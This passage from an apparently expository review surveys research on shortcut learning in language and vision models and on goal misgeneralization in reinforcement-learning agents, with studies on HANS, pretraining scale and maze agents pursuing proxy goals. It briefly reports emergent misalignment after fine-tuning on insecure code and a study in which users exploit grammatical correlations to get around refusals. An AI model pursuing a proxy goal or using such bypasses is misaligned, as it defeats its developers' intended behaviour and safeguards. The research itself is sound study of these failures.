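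Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, found a threshold in the share of training text that must contain certain facts before a model learns them. They mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text and tested how many of the biographies' facts a model could recall. When biographies made up 20 percent of the text, a model with 70 million parameters recalled almost nothing, even after seeing each biography about 3,000 times. Its recall began to improve steadily only when the share exceeded about 30 percent.

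Gu and colleagues explain this by limited capacity. A small model can't store everything, so it does best by using its capacity where each unit reduces the loss per example the most. For a shortcut, this means a model with no spare capacity would learn the intended rule only if H(ε) were larger than the reduction in loss it could get by using the same capacity for something else. Both quantities are averages per example, so dataset size cancels out and only the share of exceptions matters. In the free energy formula, by contrast, the complexity penalty per example shrinks towards zero as n grows, so with enough data the reduction in loss from any rule can outweigh its penalty.

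The two findings are compatible if the behaviour in the experiments by Souly and colleagues took up little capacity, as seems likely for a single exception, whereas the 70-million-parameter model had to store 320,000 biographies. Gu and colleagues also found that the required share falls as models grow, following a power law. A fixed count is therefore most plausible when the intended rule takes up little capacity and the model has capacity to spare, provided that the model doesn't use it to memorise the exceptions instead.

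## Experiments on pretraining and scale: do larger, better-trained models drop shortcuts after fine-tuning?

The networks in the coloured-digit experiment started from random parameters, but developers now usually pretrain a model on a large general collection of text or images before fine-tuning it on a task. Pretraining could make a shortcut easier to unlearn, even with the same fine-tuning data. Marty and colleagues suggested, but did not test, that pretraining supplies part of a complex rule in advance. For example, a language model that already tracks who did what to whom would need to learn little more to use a rule based on sentence meaning, so the complexity gap between that rule and a shortcut would be smaller.

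The effect could be large. In the earlier free energy calculation, narrowing the gap from 50 to 5 lowered the critical count from 80 to 6.

But pretraining can also make a shortcut easier to learn. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on something narrow, such as writing insecure code, begins to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) treats this as shortcut learning. On this view, the pretrained model already represents some general factor that correlates with the training answers, and fine-tuning makes it rely on that factor. The paper's method removed all the misaligned answers from a 32-billion-parameter coding model and kept 98 percent of its performance on the task, so the task did not require the factor. Whether pretraining helps therefore depends on whether it makes the shortcut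 or the intended rule easier to learn.

### The HANS test

The 100 copies of BERT described earlier were tested on HANS, which McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) introduced in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. HANS contains 30,000 pairs of sentences, built from templates, in which the second sentence uses only words from the first. The first sentence implies the second in half of the pairs, so a model that answers yes whenever the words overlap scores 50 percent.

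HANS also covers two narrower versions of the shortcut. In the first, a model treats a sentence as implying any unbroken run of words within it, so it wrongly labels "The actor danced" as implied by "The doctor near the actor danced". The second applies only to complete clauses, as when a model labels "The artist slept" as implied by "If the artist slept, the actor ran".

McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on MNLI, a standard set of 392,702 sentence pairs, and trained three older networks on it from scratch. All four models scored well on ordinary pairs but mostly below 10 percent on pairs where the shortcut gave the wrong answer. On a sample of HANS, linguists scored 97 percent and online workers scored 76 percent. The workers made about as many mistakes when the right answer was yes as when it was no, so the shortcut does not explain their errors.

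MNLI contains 2,158 pairs that support the overlap rule and 261 that contradict it. About half of the 261 have a negation in the first sentence only ("I don't care" and "I care"), so a model can handle them with a second shortcut about negation. The best overlap-only rule would have a total loss of about 830 nats on all 2,419 pairs. Under the free energy formula, for a dataset the size of MNLI, that loss is enough to dislodge the shortcut if the complexity gap is below about 64. If the negation shortcut handles its half of the exceptions, the limit drops to about 38. Nobody has measured the gap for BERT.

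BERT could probably represent the grammar it failed to use. The same version does well at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling the subject from other nouns, yet it was wrong on every pair that swapped subject and object. McCoy and colleagues concluded that the MNLI examples had not clearly shown how grammar bears on the task.

The researchers then added 30,000 new pairs in the style of HANS to the training set, increasing its size by about 8 percent. BERT and the two older networks that can use word order now did very well. To check whether the models had only memorised the templates, they left some types of sentence out of the added data. BERT handled several of the missing types correctly. But when the added passive sentences all had the answer no, it got every passive sentence wrong when the answer was yes. BERT had apparently learned a new shortcut from the added examples,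 so their variety matters as well as their number.

### Rare exceptions and longer fine-tuning

In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) asked why pretrained models do better on HANS. After fine-tuning on MNLI, the pretrained models averaged between 62.5 and 77.1 percent, while a BERT network without pretraining scored 49.9 percent. One possible explanation was that pretraining had taught the models enough grammar to work out the right rule without seeing exceptions to the shortcut.

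To test this, Tu and colleagues removed pairs whose answer was no from MNLI, starting with those whose words overlapped most. After they removed 6.4 percent of the training set, most of the pretrained models scored close to 50 percent. Removing the same number of random pairs made no difference. The models had therefore generalised from the exceptions in the fine-tuning data, and pretraining had made them better at this.

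Tu and colleagues emphasise that the exceptions were few, counting 727 pairs that overlap completely and have the answer no. But 6.4 percent of MNLI is about 25,000 pairs, most of which overlap only partly. The models may have learned from those too, so 727 is not a measurement of how many exceptions are needed.

Longer fine-tuning helped too. Accuracy on ordinary pairs levelled off after about three passes through the data, but accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. With longer fine-tuning, the smaller version of BERT averaged 62.5 percent on HANS, compared with 53.8 percent in the original HANS experiment. The dataset was the same, so part of the model's reliance on word overlap was due to short training. Extra passes did not help the bird classifier in the same way. It eventually got every exception in its training set right but still did poorly on new ones, whereas BERT learned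 something from the exceptions that carried over to new sentences.

Pretraining did not help with a similar shortcut in another task, judging whether two questions mean the same thing. Two questions made of the same words usually do, and the training set of 364,000 pairs contains only 247 exceptions. On a test made of such exceptions and similar pairs, pretrained models scored between 36.1 and 42.6 percent, while the network without pretraining scored 40.6 percent.

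Tu and colleagues suspected that these exceptions were harder to learn from. They fine-tuned models directly on about 12,000 examples from each test. The models quickly reached 100 percent accuracy on HANS but had difficulty reaching 90 percent on the question pairs, which are about twice as long and have more complex grammar. HANS is also unusually easy to learn because it comes from a small set of templates. A critical count measured on one kind of exception may therefore be far too low for another, even if both break a word-overlap shortcut.

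### Representing a feature and preferring it

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, measured how much pretraining text a model needs before it starts to rely more on grammar than on surface cues. They pretrained 12 versions of RoBERTa, a language model with the same design as BERT, three on each of four amounts of text, from 1 million to 1 billion words. They compared these with the public version of RoBERTa, which was pretrained on about 30 billion words.

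They then built 20 classification tasks by pairing four linguistic features with five surface features. The linguistic features included whether the main verb ends in "-ing" and whether the sentence has an irregular past-tense verb. The surface features included whether the sentence contains "the" and whether it is in title case. In the basic version of each task, both features matched the label in every training sentence, so the training data favoured neither. In the test sentences, the two features predicted opposite labels. The test sentences also came from different templates, so a model could not succeed by recognising a template.

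Before comparing preferences, Warstadt and colleagues checked that each model could use each feature when only that feature predicted the label. Even models pretrained on only 1 million words could use most of the features. The exceptions were two linguistic features that took about 100 million words: whether a sentence contains an adjective, and the difference in structure between "Sue is eager to sleep" and "Sue is likely to sleep". They excluded runs that failed this check from their main comparison.

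Models needed far more pretraining text before they preferred the linguistic features. Warstadt and colleagues measured how strongly a model favoured the surface features by replacing 0.1, 0.3 or 1 percent of the 10,000 training sentences with exceptions, whose labels matched the linguistic feature but not the surface one.

| Words of pretraining text | Exceptions, out of 10,000 sentences, at which the overall preference switched |
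|---|---|
| 1 million | No complete switch even at 100 |
| 10 million | Between 30 and 100 |
| 100 million | Between 30 and 100 |
| 1 billion | Between 10 and 30 |
| About 30 billion | Already divided between the two with no exceptions |

A model could therefore represent most of these features after 1 million words, but even 1 billion words did not make it prefer them in an exact tie. Increasing pretraining from 10 million to 1 billion words lowered the number of exceptions needed by perhaps a factor of three, though the tested amounts are too far apart to give a precise figure.

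The result also depended on which features competed. Most models ignored sentence length without needing any exceptions, but models strongly favored title case. When title case competed with irregular verbs, the public model needed 10 exceptions, the models pretrained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed 100, and the 1-million-word models never adopted the linguistic rule. When the surface feature was the presence of "the", the public model usually followed the linguistic feature without needing any exceptions.

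When two solutions have exactly the same loss, the free energy formula favours the one with the lower LLC. If the formula applies here, pretraining must have made a rule about verb forms less complex for this network than a rule about a single common word. Alternatively, fine-tuning may leave the network so close to where it started that the formula does not apply. Warstadt and colleagues did not measure complexity, so their results are compatible with both explanations.

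The models also differed in more than the amount of text. Network size could vary with it, and the public model's text included news and web pages as well as books and Wikipedia. There was only one public model, so the evidence for the final step from 1 billion to 30 billion words depends on a single pretraining run. Warstadt and colleagues also note that the public model still relies on shortcuts in natural tasks such as MNLI, which require much more than recognising a verb form.

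### Predicting how many exceptions a model needs

In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) tested whether how easily a shortcut can be extracted from a pretrained model, relative to the intended feature, predicts how many exceptions to the shortcut the model needs before dropping it. They measured how hard each feature was to extract by its description length, using the same block-by-block coding as Marty and colleagues, and divided the shortcut's description length by the intended feature's. A ratio above 1 means the intended feature is easier to extract.

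They first trained a small network from scratch on sequences of ten numbers. The shortcut was always the presence of the number 2. When the intended feature was the presence of the number 1, which is just as easy to detect, the network made no errors once 0.1 percent of the examples broke the shortcut. When the intended feature was whether the first and last numbers matched, the network kept making errors even when such examples made up a large share of the data.

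The estimated description lengths were about 290 bits for the first intended feature and about 398,000 for the second. The second figure cannot be literal, because listing the 200,000 yes-or-no labels would take only 200,000 bits. Lovering and colleagues explain that their classifiers overfitted small blocks of data, which inflated the totals. The ratio of the two figures is therefore better treated as a comparison of how fast the network learns each feature.

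The main experiment fine-tuned pretrained models to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, using 20 pairs of intended and shortcut features. It measured, for each pair, the lowest share of exceptions (training examples where the shortcut fails) at which a model's performance was almost perfect. Models needed fewer exceptions when the ratio of the intended feature's extractability to the shortcut's was higher. The rank correlation between this ratio and the share of exceptions needed was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, and −0.67 and −0.50 for the text-generating models T5 and GPT-2. In most cases the ratio predicted the share needed better than the extractability of either feature alone. When the intended feature was easier to extract than the shortcut, models often learned it even without exceptions.

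This helps explain the gap that Warstadt and colleagues found. Their control tasks showed that models could learn a linguistic feature, but a surface cue can be even easier to learn. Further pretraining shifts a model's preference toward the linguistic feature only when it makes that feature easier to learn relative to the surface cue.

Lovering and colleagues say that they have not shown extractability to be the cause. Showing this would require making one feature easier to extract before fine-tuning, for instance by training on a related task, and checking whether the model then needs fewer exceptions. Tu and colleagues ran a similar experiment, fine-tuning models on several related datasets at once, but did not measure extractability. Accuracy on difficult examples rose, mainly because the models generalised better from the exceptions. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models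 is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extends the idea to fine-tuning with rewards.

### Separating model size from pretraining data

Developers often increase a model's size and pretraining data together, so it is hard to tell which of them matters. Comparing the models that Tu and colleagues fine-tuned roughly separates the two effects, because BERT and RoBERTa each come in two sizes and RoBERTa was pretrained on about ten times as much text. The table shows percent accuracy.

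| Model | Parameters | Pretraining text | HANS | Questions made of the same words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, not pretrained | 110 million | None | 49.9 | 40.6 |
| BERT, base | 110 million | 16 GB | 62.5 | 36.1 |
| BERT, large | 340 million | 16 GB | 71.4 | 40.1 |
| RoBERTa, base | 110 million | 160 GB | 74.1 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa, large | 340 million | 160 GB | 77.1 | 39.5 |

On HANS, tripling the model's size added 9 points with the smaller amount of pretraining text and 3 with the larger. Increasing the text tenfold added 12 points for the smaller model and 6 for the larger. Neither change clearly helped on the question pairs. Even the large RoBERTa, which had the best HANS score, still relied heavily on the shortcut. If it was right on nearly every pair where the shortcut works, it was right on only about 54 percent of the others.

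The benefit of size contrasts with the hair-colour experiment, in which wider networks did worse on the group where the shortcut gave the wrong answer. A larger network can memorise exceptions more easily, but after pretraining it may also generalise from them better. Whether size helps could depend on which effect is stronger.

Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues (2023) found mostly similar results in *Think Twice*, which tested seven shortcuts in question answering. They fine-tuned models on SQuAD, where the answer to each question is a phrase in an accompanying passage. One shortcut is to choose a phrase that appears near words from the question. For each shortcut, they split the test questions by whether the shortcut was likely to work, then measured the difference in a model's accuracy between the two groups. More pretraining data generally reduced this difference. Switching from the smaller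 RoBERTa to the larger one gave the largest average reduction, 1.2 points.

Both trends had exceptions. The larger RoBERTa did not improve on questions with long answers, although people also find those harder. RoBERTa was more sensitive than BERT to how many names of the right type appeared in the passage, such as personal names for a "who" question. Mikula and colleagues speculate that more pretraining data may make it easier for a model to replace the task with a simpler one, in this case finding a name. Pretraining is supposed to have the opposite effect, but the result fits the idea that reliance on a shortcut depends on how easy it is compared with the intended task, since pretraining can also teach a model to recognise names.

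Mikula and colleagues also tested two existing models that had been trained on many tasks at once. Flan-T5 relied on the shortcuts barely more than people do, while T0 relied on them more than the models fine-tuned on SQuAD did. Of the two, only Flan-T5 had SQuAD among its training tasks, so breadth of training alone does not explain the difference.

A larger model's higher score on a new dataset is weak evidence that it has dropped a shortcut. When Mikula and colleagues fine-tuned the larger RoBERTa on other question-answering datasets, it learned the same shortcuts, sometimes more strongly. Only one dataset, with questions people had written specifically to fool a model, consistently reduced reliance on them.

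*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) is the largest recent comparison. It tested 194 models that match images to text, with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters and between 13 million and 12.8 billion pretraining examples. It used ImageNet to measure overall accuracy, then two datasets that contain shortcuts. In the celebrity photographs, gender is a shortcut for hair colour. In UrbanCars, the task is to classify a car as a city type, such as a compact, or a country type, such as a pickup. Both the background and a nearby object, such as a traffic light or a cow, can mislead the model.

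The table gives rank correlations with accuracy across all the models. For the last two tests, accuracy means accuracy on the worst group. The final column covers 26 comparisons between models that differed only in size.

| Test | Correlation with parameters | Correlation with amount of data | Average effect of a larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.68 | 0.59 | +2.6 points; 25 of 26 improved |
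| Hair colour | 0.48 | 0.57 | −0.6 points; 16 of 26 got worse |
| UrbanCars | 0.05 | 0.41 | −4.2 points; 12 improved, 13 got worse |

On hair colour, larger models did better across the whole collection but not when other factors were equal, so the overall correlation probably reflects other advantages of the larger models, such as better data. On UrbanCars, the average effect of model size was negative, but the outcomes were so evenly divided that a developer could not predict whether a larger model would help or hurt.

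Data quality also seemed to matter. Models pretrained on a filtered dataset of about 2 billion examples averaged 78.7 percent on the worst UrbanCars group, compared with 54.1 percent for an unfiltered dataset of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues attribute this difference to curation alone. This claim is probably too strong, because the two averages cover different model designs and the developers of the filtered dataset had enhanced it in other ways. In comparisons with the same model family and image settings, models pretrained on larger and better-filtered datasets still tended to do better.

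None of these 194 models was fine-tuned for the tests, so any misleading associations they relied on came from pretraining. The study therefore cannot show how easily fine-tuning would remove them. It does show that pretraining on more images and text can itself introduce shortcuts, and that overall accuracy is a poor guide to them. For example, three models that scored between 83 and 85 percent on ImageNet ranged from 31.2 to 86.4 percent on the worst UrbanCars group.

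### Examples in the prompt

Language models can also learn a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to their parameters. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) studied this in two versions of GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. Each prompt contained 16 labelled examples that fit two rules equally well. Both versions were much more likely to label a review by its sentiment than by cues such as its length or final punctuation mark.

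The two versions differed on harder tasks. When both meaning and word overlap could explain the labels of the MNLI examples, the basic version followed word overlap on 69.5 percent of test pairs. The version OpenAI had also trained to follow instructions did so on 39.2 percent. Si and colleagues suggest that instruction training may have exposed that version to similar tasks. Model size is an unlikely explanation, since they describe the main differences between the versions as the pretraining data and the instruction training.

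Si and colleagues then replaced half of the examples with ones that fit the dataset's usual rule but not the shortcut. Averaged over tasks other than sentiment, agreement with the usual rule rose from 39.5 to 52.4 percent for the basic version and from 59.1 to 68.5 percent for the instruction-trained version. Even with these examples, the basic version barely preferred the usual rule.

The instruction-trained version's preferences were a disadvantage when a user wanted something unusual, such as sorting reviews by punctuation. Replacing half of the examples raised its agreement with such rules only from 30.5 to 51.6 percent. Adding a short explanation after each example worked better, raising agreement to 64.3 percent. A preference acquired in earlier training helps only when it matches the user's intended task. Gradient starvation could have shaped these preferences during pretraining, but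 not during adaptation, because the model's parameters don't change while it processes the prompt.

### Language models since 2025

Much larger language models still learned shortcuts from their fine-tuning data. Murray and colleagues searched automatically for prompts that made the leading models of late 2025 behave inappropriately. When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 denied it and then gave 13 as the correct answer. As with BERT and grammar, the model had the relevant knowledge, in this case the correct sum, but did not use it to choose its response.

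The search produced 75 prompts for each model and type of failure. In Anthropic's Claude 4.5 family, the share that led to an unjustified contradiction was 52 percent for Haiku, 39 percent for the mid-range Sonnet and 9 percent for Opus, the most capable. The pattern did not hold for unnecessary computer code, where the share was 28 percent for Haiku, 15 percent for Sonnet and 32 percent for Opus. The search was designed to find failures, so these figures are not everyday error rates. The three models may also differ in their training data as well as in size.

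Further training does not reliably remove shortcuts. Murray and colleagues found that correlations the open model Tülu 3 learned in the first stage of fine-tuning persisted through later stages, including reinforcement learning.

*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) compares model sizes more cleanly. Its experiments fine-tuned models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters to recall facts about people and to answer "I don't know" about unfamiliar people. Stronger spurious correlations in the data made the models worse at both tasks, and larger models did no better.

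Evidence about commercial models is harder to interpret because their training data are secret. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) found that language models rely on a correlation between a sentence's grammatical structure and its subject area, and that users can exploit this to get around refusals. The paper calls its results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative, because it could not confirm that either model was trained on the dataset containing the correlation. It also did not test models that reason step by step before answering.

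Changing the fine-tuning data has had clearer effects than changing the model's size, though those effects vary. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared three fine-tuning methods on mathematics, instruction-following and questions about documents, with the degree of spurious correlation set at either 10 or 90 percent. Models often, but not always, did worse at 90 percent, and no method was best in every case.

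*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested whether learning to avoid some shortcuts helps a model avoid others. It collected 124 misleading patterns from questions about real images and tested 15 image-and-text models on them. All the leading models often followed the patterns. Fine-tuning on synthetic examples made models better at handling patterns that the examples did not include, so developers may not need separate counterexamples for every shortcut. But the fine-tuning also lowered overall performance, possibly because some of the shortcuts had been helping the models answer ordinary questions.

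## Agents that learn a proxy goal: experiments in reinforcement learning

In most of the experiments described so far, every training example came with the right answer. An agent trained by reinforcement learning gets only a reward, often at the very end of a task, so when its shortcut fails, it isn't shown what it should have done instead. Its actions also partly determine which situations it encounters.

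An agent's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The agent's return is the total reward it collects in one attempt at a task. Later rewards are usually discounted, so a reward t steps later counts for γ^t of its value, where γ is slightly below 1. Regret is the best achievable average return minus the policy's average return, and it serves the same purpose as loss in classification.

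*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of an agent that stays competent in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tightened the definition by requiring that the agent could also achieve the intended goal in the new environment after a little extra training. Without that condition, the failure might only be a lack of ability.

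### A coin at the end of every level

CoinRun is a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 randomly generated levels, with the coin always at the far right. When they later put the coin in random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

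The raw success rate does not reliably show whether an agent is seeking the coin, because an agent that ignores the coin often runs into it anyway. In a repeat of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13 percent of levels, compared with 55.50 percent for a baseline agent. The trained agent did not seek out the coin, and the small difference could come from better avoidance of monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues also corrected for accidental contact, by measuring how often an agent would touch an invisible coin.

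Langosco and colleagues then trained new agents with the coin placed at random in some of the training levels. When only 2 percent of levels had a random coin, the agents missed the coin much less often, and larger shares reduced the misses further. That 2 percent was about 2,000 of the 100,000 levels, and an agent could play each one many times. They didn't test any share between zero and 2 percent, so fewer levels might have been enough.

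A small change in where the coin appears can also prevent agents from learning the proxy goal. Shah, Varma and colleagues placed the coin at random within the last fifth of each level, and the agents learned to find coins anywhere in a level. A similar change did much less in a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese in the top right corner. Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around that corner, and the agents kept relying on the location until the region was quite large, possibly because an agent that heads for the corner and then wanders will often find cheese nearby. Agents with the proxy goal would then be pursuing the wrong goal in many levels but lose little reward in each, which would keep the difference in regret small.

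It is also hard to tell exactly which proxy goal an agent has learned. Each CoinRun agent had an actor that chose actions and a critic that estimated future reward. The critic's estimates were highest next to the wall at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference. When Langosco and colleagues made that wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. The actor had learned to move right and the critic had learned to value the wall, although both had trained on the same levels with the same reward.

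Langosco and colleagues expected proxy goals to be easier to learn either because they use simpler features or because they give the agent something to aim for more often. They measured neither, so their experiments show that proxy goals occur, but not that simplicity causes them. Shah, Varma and colleagues say they designed many of their examples to produce the failure, so those examples are weak evidence of how common it is.

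### Three mazes with rare exceptions

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues tested shares of exceptions much smaller than 2 percent and found that whether a small share is enough depends on the task. They used three maze games in which a mouse moves around a 13 by 13 grid with randomly placed walls.

In "cheese in the corner", the mouse earns a reward for reaching the cheese, which is usually in the top left corner. In "cheese on a dish", the cheese usually lies on a dish, and touching either ends the game. In "keys and chests", the mouse earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up a key. Most training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key is a good strategy. In the distinguishing levels, where the proxy goal and the intended goal lead to different behaviour, there are 10 keys and 3 chests,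 so a mouse that collects every key wastes time.

The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001 to 10 percent. They trained the agents with domain randomisation, the standard method, which draws new levels from a fixed mix throughout training, and then tested them only on distinguishing levels. Agents pursued the proxy goal until the share reached about 10 percent in the corner and chest games, and about 1 percent in the dish game.

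Agents that did badly on the test levels still performed well on ordinary ones. They also scored highly when the researchers counted visits to the corner or the dish instead of the cheese, so they could navigate well but were pursuing the wrong goal.

The threshold in the dish game depended on how prominently the dish appeared in the agent's input. The input is a stack of grids, each marking where one kind of object is. The main experiments used one grid for the cheese and six identical ones for the dish. With a single grid for the dish, agents were fairly likely to learn the intended goal even when distinguishing levels were rare. Under standard training, agents learned the proxy goal much more often when the input included extra copies of the dish grid.

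Copying the dish grid strengthens the signal from the dish in the first steps of training without changing how often the dish leads to the cheese or, in any obvious way, how complex it is to head for the dish. This resembles the effect Hermann and colleagues found when they enlarged a feature in an image, and it fits the gradient account better than the Bayesian one. The Bayesian account could still be right about the long run, because the researchers varied the number of copies only at a fixed training length of 200 million steps.

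Longer training helped a little. In the dish game with 0.1 percent distinguishing levels, agents gradually stopped pursuing the dish as training continued beyond 200 million steps. When distinguishing levels were rarer, agents trained for 1.5 billion steps still did worse than agents trained for 200 million steps with most of the alternative methods described below.

### Why a near-optimal agent can have the wrong goal

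A simple theorem in the same paper shows why training can end at a policy that pursues the proxy goal when distinguishing levels are rare. Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1, that a share α of the training levels are distinguishing, and that training ends at some policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible. A policy that pursues the proxy goal everywhere loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level and is optimal on the rest, so its average return is at most α below the best. If α is no larger than ε, training can end at this policy.

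The same policy can fail badly after training. If a share β of the new levels are distinguishing and the policy loses more than C on each of them, its average loss is more than βC. If α is 0.001, β is 1 and C is 0.8, an agent within a thousandth of the best training score could lose more than 80 percent of the maximum return on the new levels.

The theorem includes no assumption about which policies a network tends to learn, so it proves only that this outcome is possible. It also has no term for the amount of data. The tolerance ε stands for imperfect optimisation, which longer training should reduce, so the improvement in the dish game is consistent with the theorem.

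### Letting an adversary choose the levels

If rarity is the problem, a training method could find the rare levels and use them more often. Minimax regret training does this with an adversary, an automatic procedure that selects levels where the agent's regret is high. An agent that always runs to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and high regret when it isn't, so the adversary should keep selecting levels with the cheese elsewhere.

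In the ideal case, this approach solves the problem. When an agent can see the whole level, some policy is optimal on every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has an average regret of at most ε on any mix of levels, including mixes not used in training. The proof assumes that the adversary always finds the worst levels, and the approach needs a reward that is still correct in those levels.

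Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two practical versions. One keeps a store of levels with high estimated regret and replays them during training. The other also makes small edits to stored levels, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point. In the corner game, agents trained with either version learned the intended goal when 1 percent of the generated levels were distinguishing, while standard training failed at that share.

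When given exact calculations of the best possible return, the editing version worked well in all three games, even when only one generated level in 100,000 was distinguishing. It came across only about 16 such levels in a corner-game run, as estimated from the published settings. Its edits never moved the cheese, but they produced many variants of each level it found.

The best possible return can rarely be calculated exactly outside small games, so the researchers also tried estimating it as the highest return the agent had ever achieved on a level. With this estimate, the editing version did worse than standard training in the chest game. An agent that over-collects keys rarely gets a high return on a distinguishing level, even by luck, so its estimated regret there was small and the adversary overlooked those levels.

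An adversary that chose the levels with the lowest return, instead of the highest regret, failed for a different reason. In the corner game, it filled most of its store with levels in which walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, and the agents learned almost nothing.

### The free energy formula for regret

Elliott and colleagues extended the Bayesian account to agents by replacing loss with regret. Their posterior multiplies the prior weight of each setting of the network by e^(−nG), where n is the number of trajectories (complete attempts at a level) and G is the policy's average regret on them. Because earlier versions of the agent produced many of those trajectories, the calculation reweights each one by how likely the policy under evaluation would have been to produce it. The free energy of a region is then approximately

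F ≈ nG + LLC · log n,

which has the same form as for supervised learning. The equation for the critical size also carries over, with the difference in regret in place of the loss gap.

The proof assumes that no trajectory can earn more than the best expected return from its starting position. This assumption holds if every action has a fixed result and the network can represent an optimal policy. It can fail in a game of chance, where a lucky attempt may earn more than the best average return. For a policy that is only locally optimal, such as one that pursues a proxy goal, the proof requires a further condition on how much the regret estimates vary, which must be checked in each case.

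Regret also lacks a natural scale. In classification, the loss comes from probabilities, so its size has a fixed meaning. Multiplying every reward in a game by ten doesn't change which policy is best, but it multiplies the regret by ten and reduces the critical size to less than a tenth of its original value. The formula is therefore more reliable for predicting the order in which policies should appear than the number of trajectories each change should take.

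Elliott and colleagues tested the order on a simplified corner game. The grid is again 13 by 13, but its only walls are the border, which leaves an 11 by 11 open area. In 30 to 60 percent of levels the cheese is in the top left corner, and in the rest it can be anywhere. There are only 14,520 possible positions of mouse and cheese, so the researchers could calculate the regret exactly throughout training.

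The policy changed in sudden steps, with long plateaus between them. The table shows the three main phases and their LLC estimates, which come from 25 runs with γ = 0.98 and the cheese placed at random in 60 percent of levels.

| Phase | Behaviour | Average LLC estimate | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Go up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is | 28 | 6 |
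| 2 | Head for the top left corner, passing through the cheese if it lies on a shortest path | 126 | 47 |
| 3 | Go straight to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

At each change of phase, regret fell sharply and the estimated LLC rose sharply, as the theory predicts. Stopping training in phase 2 would have left the agent with a proxy goal, even though the reward was correct and more training would have removed that goal. This is the clearest measurement so far of an agent moving from a simpler proxy goal to a more complex intended one, because the LLC measures complexity separately from the order of learning.

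When γ was 0.99 and the cheese was placed at random in 60 or 70 percent of levels, every agent went directly from phase 1 to phase 3, skipping phase 2. With a higher γ, wasted moves reduce the return less, so taking a direct route to the corner has less benefit. This is consistent with the free energy formula, under which a middle phase should appear only if it reduces regret enough to justify its extra complexity. An agent therefore need not pass through every proxy goal that is simpler than the intended one.

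The LLC estimate also fell gradually late in phase 3 in every run, while the policy hardly changed. Elliott and colleagues think training was moving towards simpler ways to represent the same behaviour. The complexity of "going to the cheese" therefore depends on when one measures it, and the gap between phases 2 and 3 was larger just after the change than later.

The timing fits the theory less well. Elliott and colleagues expected that placing the cheese at random more often would increase the incentive to leave phase 1. But in their fitted line, phase 2 starts later as random placement becomes more common. With γ at 0.98, the line gives about 850 training steps before phase 2 when 40 percent of levels have randomly placed cheese, and about 1,060 when 70 percent do. The fit is close, so this is unlikely to be noise.

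A rough calculation suggests that the agents also stayed in phase 2 for longer than the formula predicts. The corner-seeking policy misses the cheese in about 71 percent of the levels where the cheese is placed randomly. When those levels make up 60 percent of the total, the policy's regret is about 0.37. With that regret and an LLC difference of about 203 between phases 2 and 3, the formula predicts a switch after around 4,600 trajectories. In one run that Elliott and colleagues describe, the agent was still seeking the corner after 2,000 training steps. Each step used a whole batch of trajectories, and even three per step would have brought the total above 4,600.

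This comparison uses the game's reward scale as given and leaves out the formula's smaller terms, so it doesn't refute the theory. Elliott and colleagues say the exact relation between their posterior and gradient descent is still an open problem, and they use the theory to generate predictions to test.

### Agents that change their own training data

The free energy calculation assumes the mix of levels is set in advance. But in two small games designed by Shah, Varma and colleagues, the agent's behaviour changed which situations it encountered.

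In one game, an agent earns reward for collecting apples and loses reward when a monster catches it. Shields destroy monsters on contact but earn no reward. An agent trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around, so collecting shields was nearly always useful. The episodes usually ended before it could destroy all the monsters. In 200-step episodes, this agent often destroyed them all and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes had experienced the period after the monsters were gone, and it behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes.

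In the other game, the agent earns a reward for chopping down trees, which grow back faster when more of them are left standing. The agent learns as it goes, with no separate test. Early in training it was so bad at chopping that getting faster always increased its reward. Once it became competent, it cut down nearly every tree and earned almost nothing for a long time. It eventually learned to leave trees standing when few were left, and both the trees and its reward recovered.

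The tree-chopping agent abandoned its proxy goal without anyone adding examples that distinguished it from the intended goal, because pursuing the proxy produced such examples. But this depended on trees being able to grow back after all of them were gone. When the researchers changed the game to prevent this, the agent chopped down every tree and could not recover.

### Too few distinguishing levels, or too little training?

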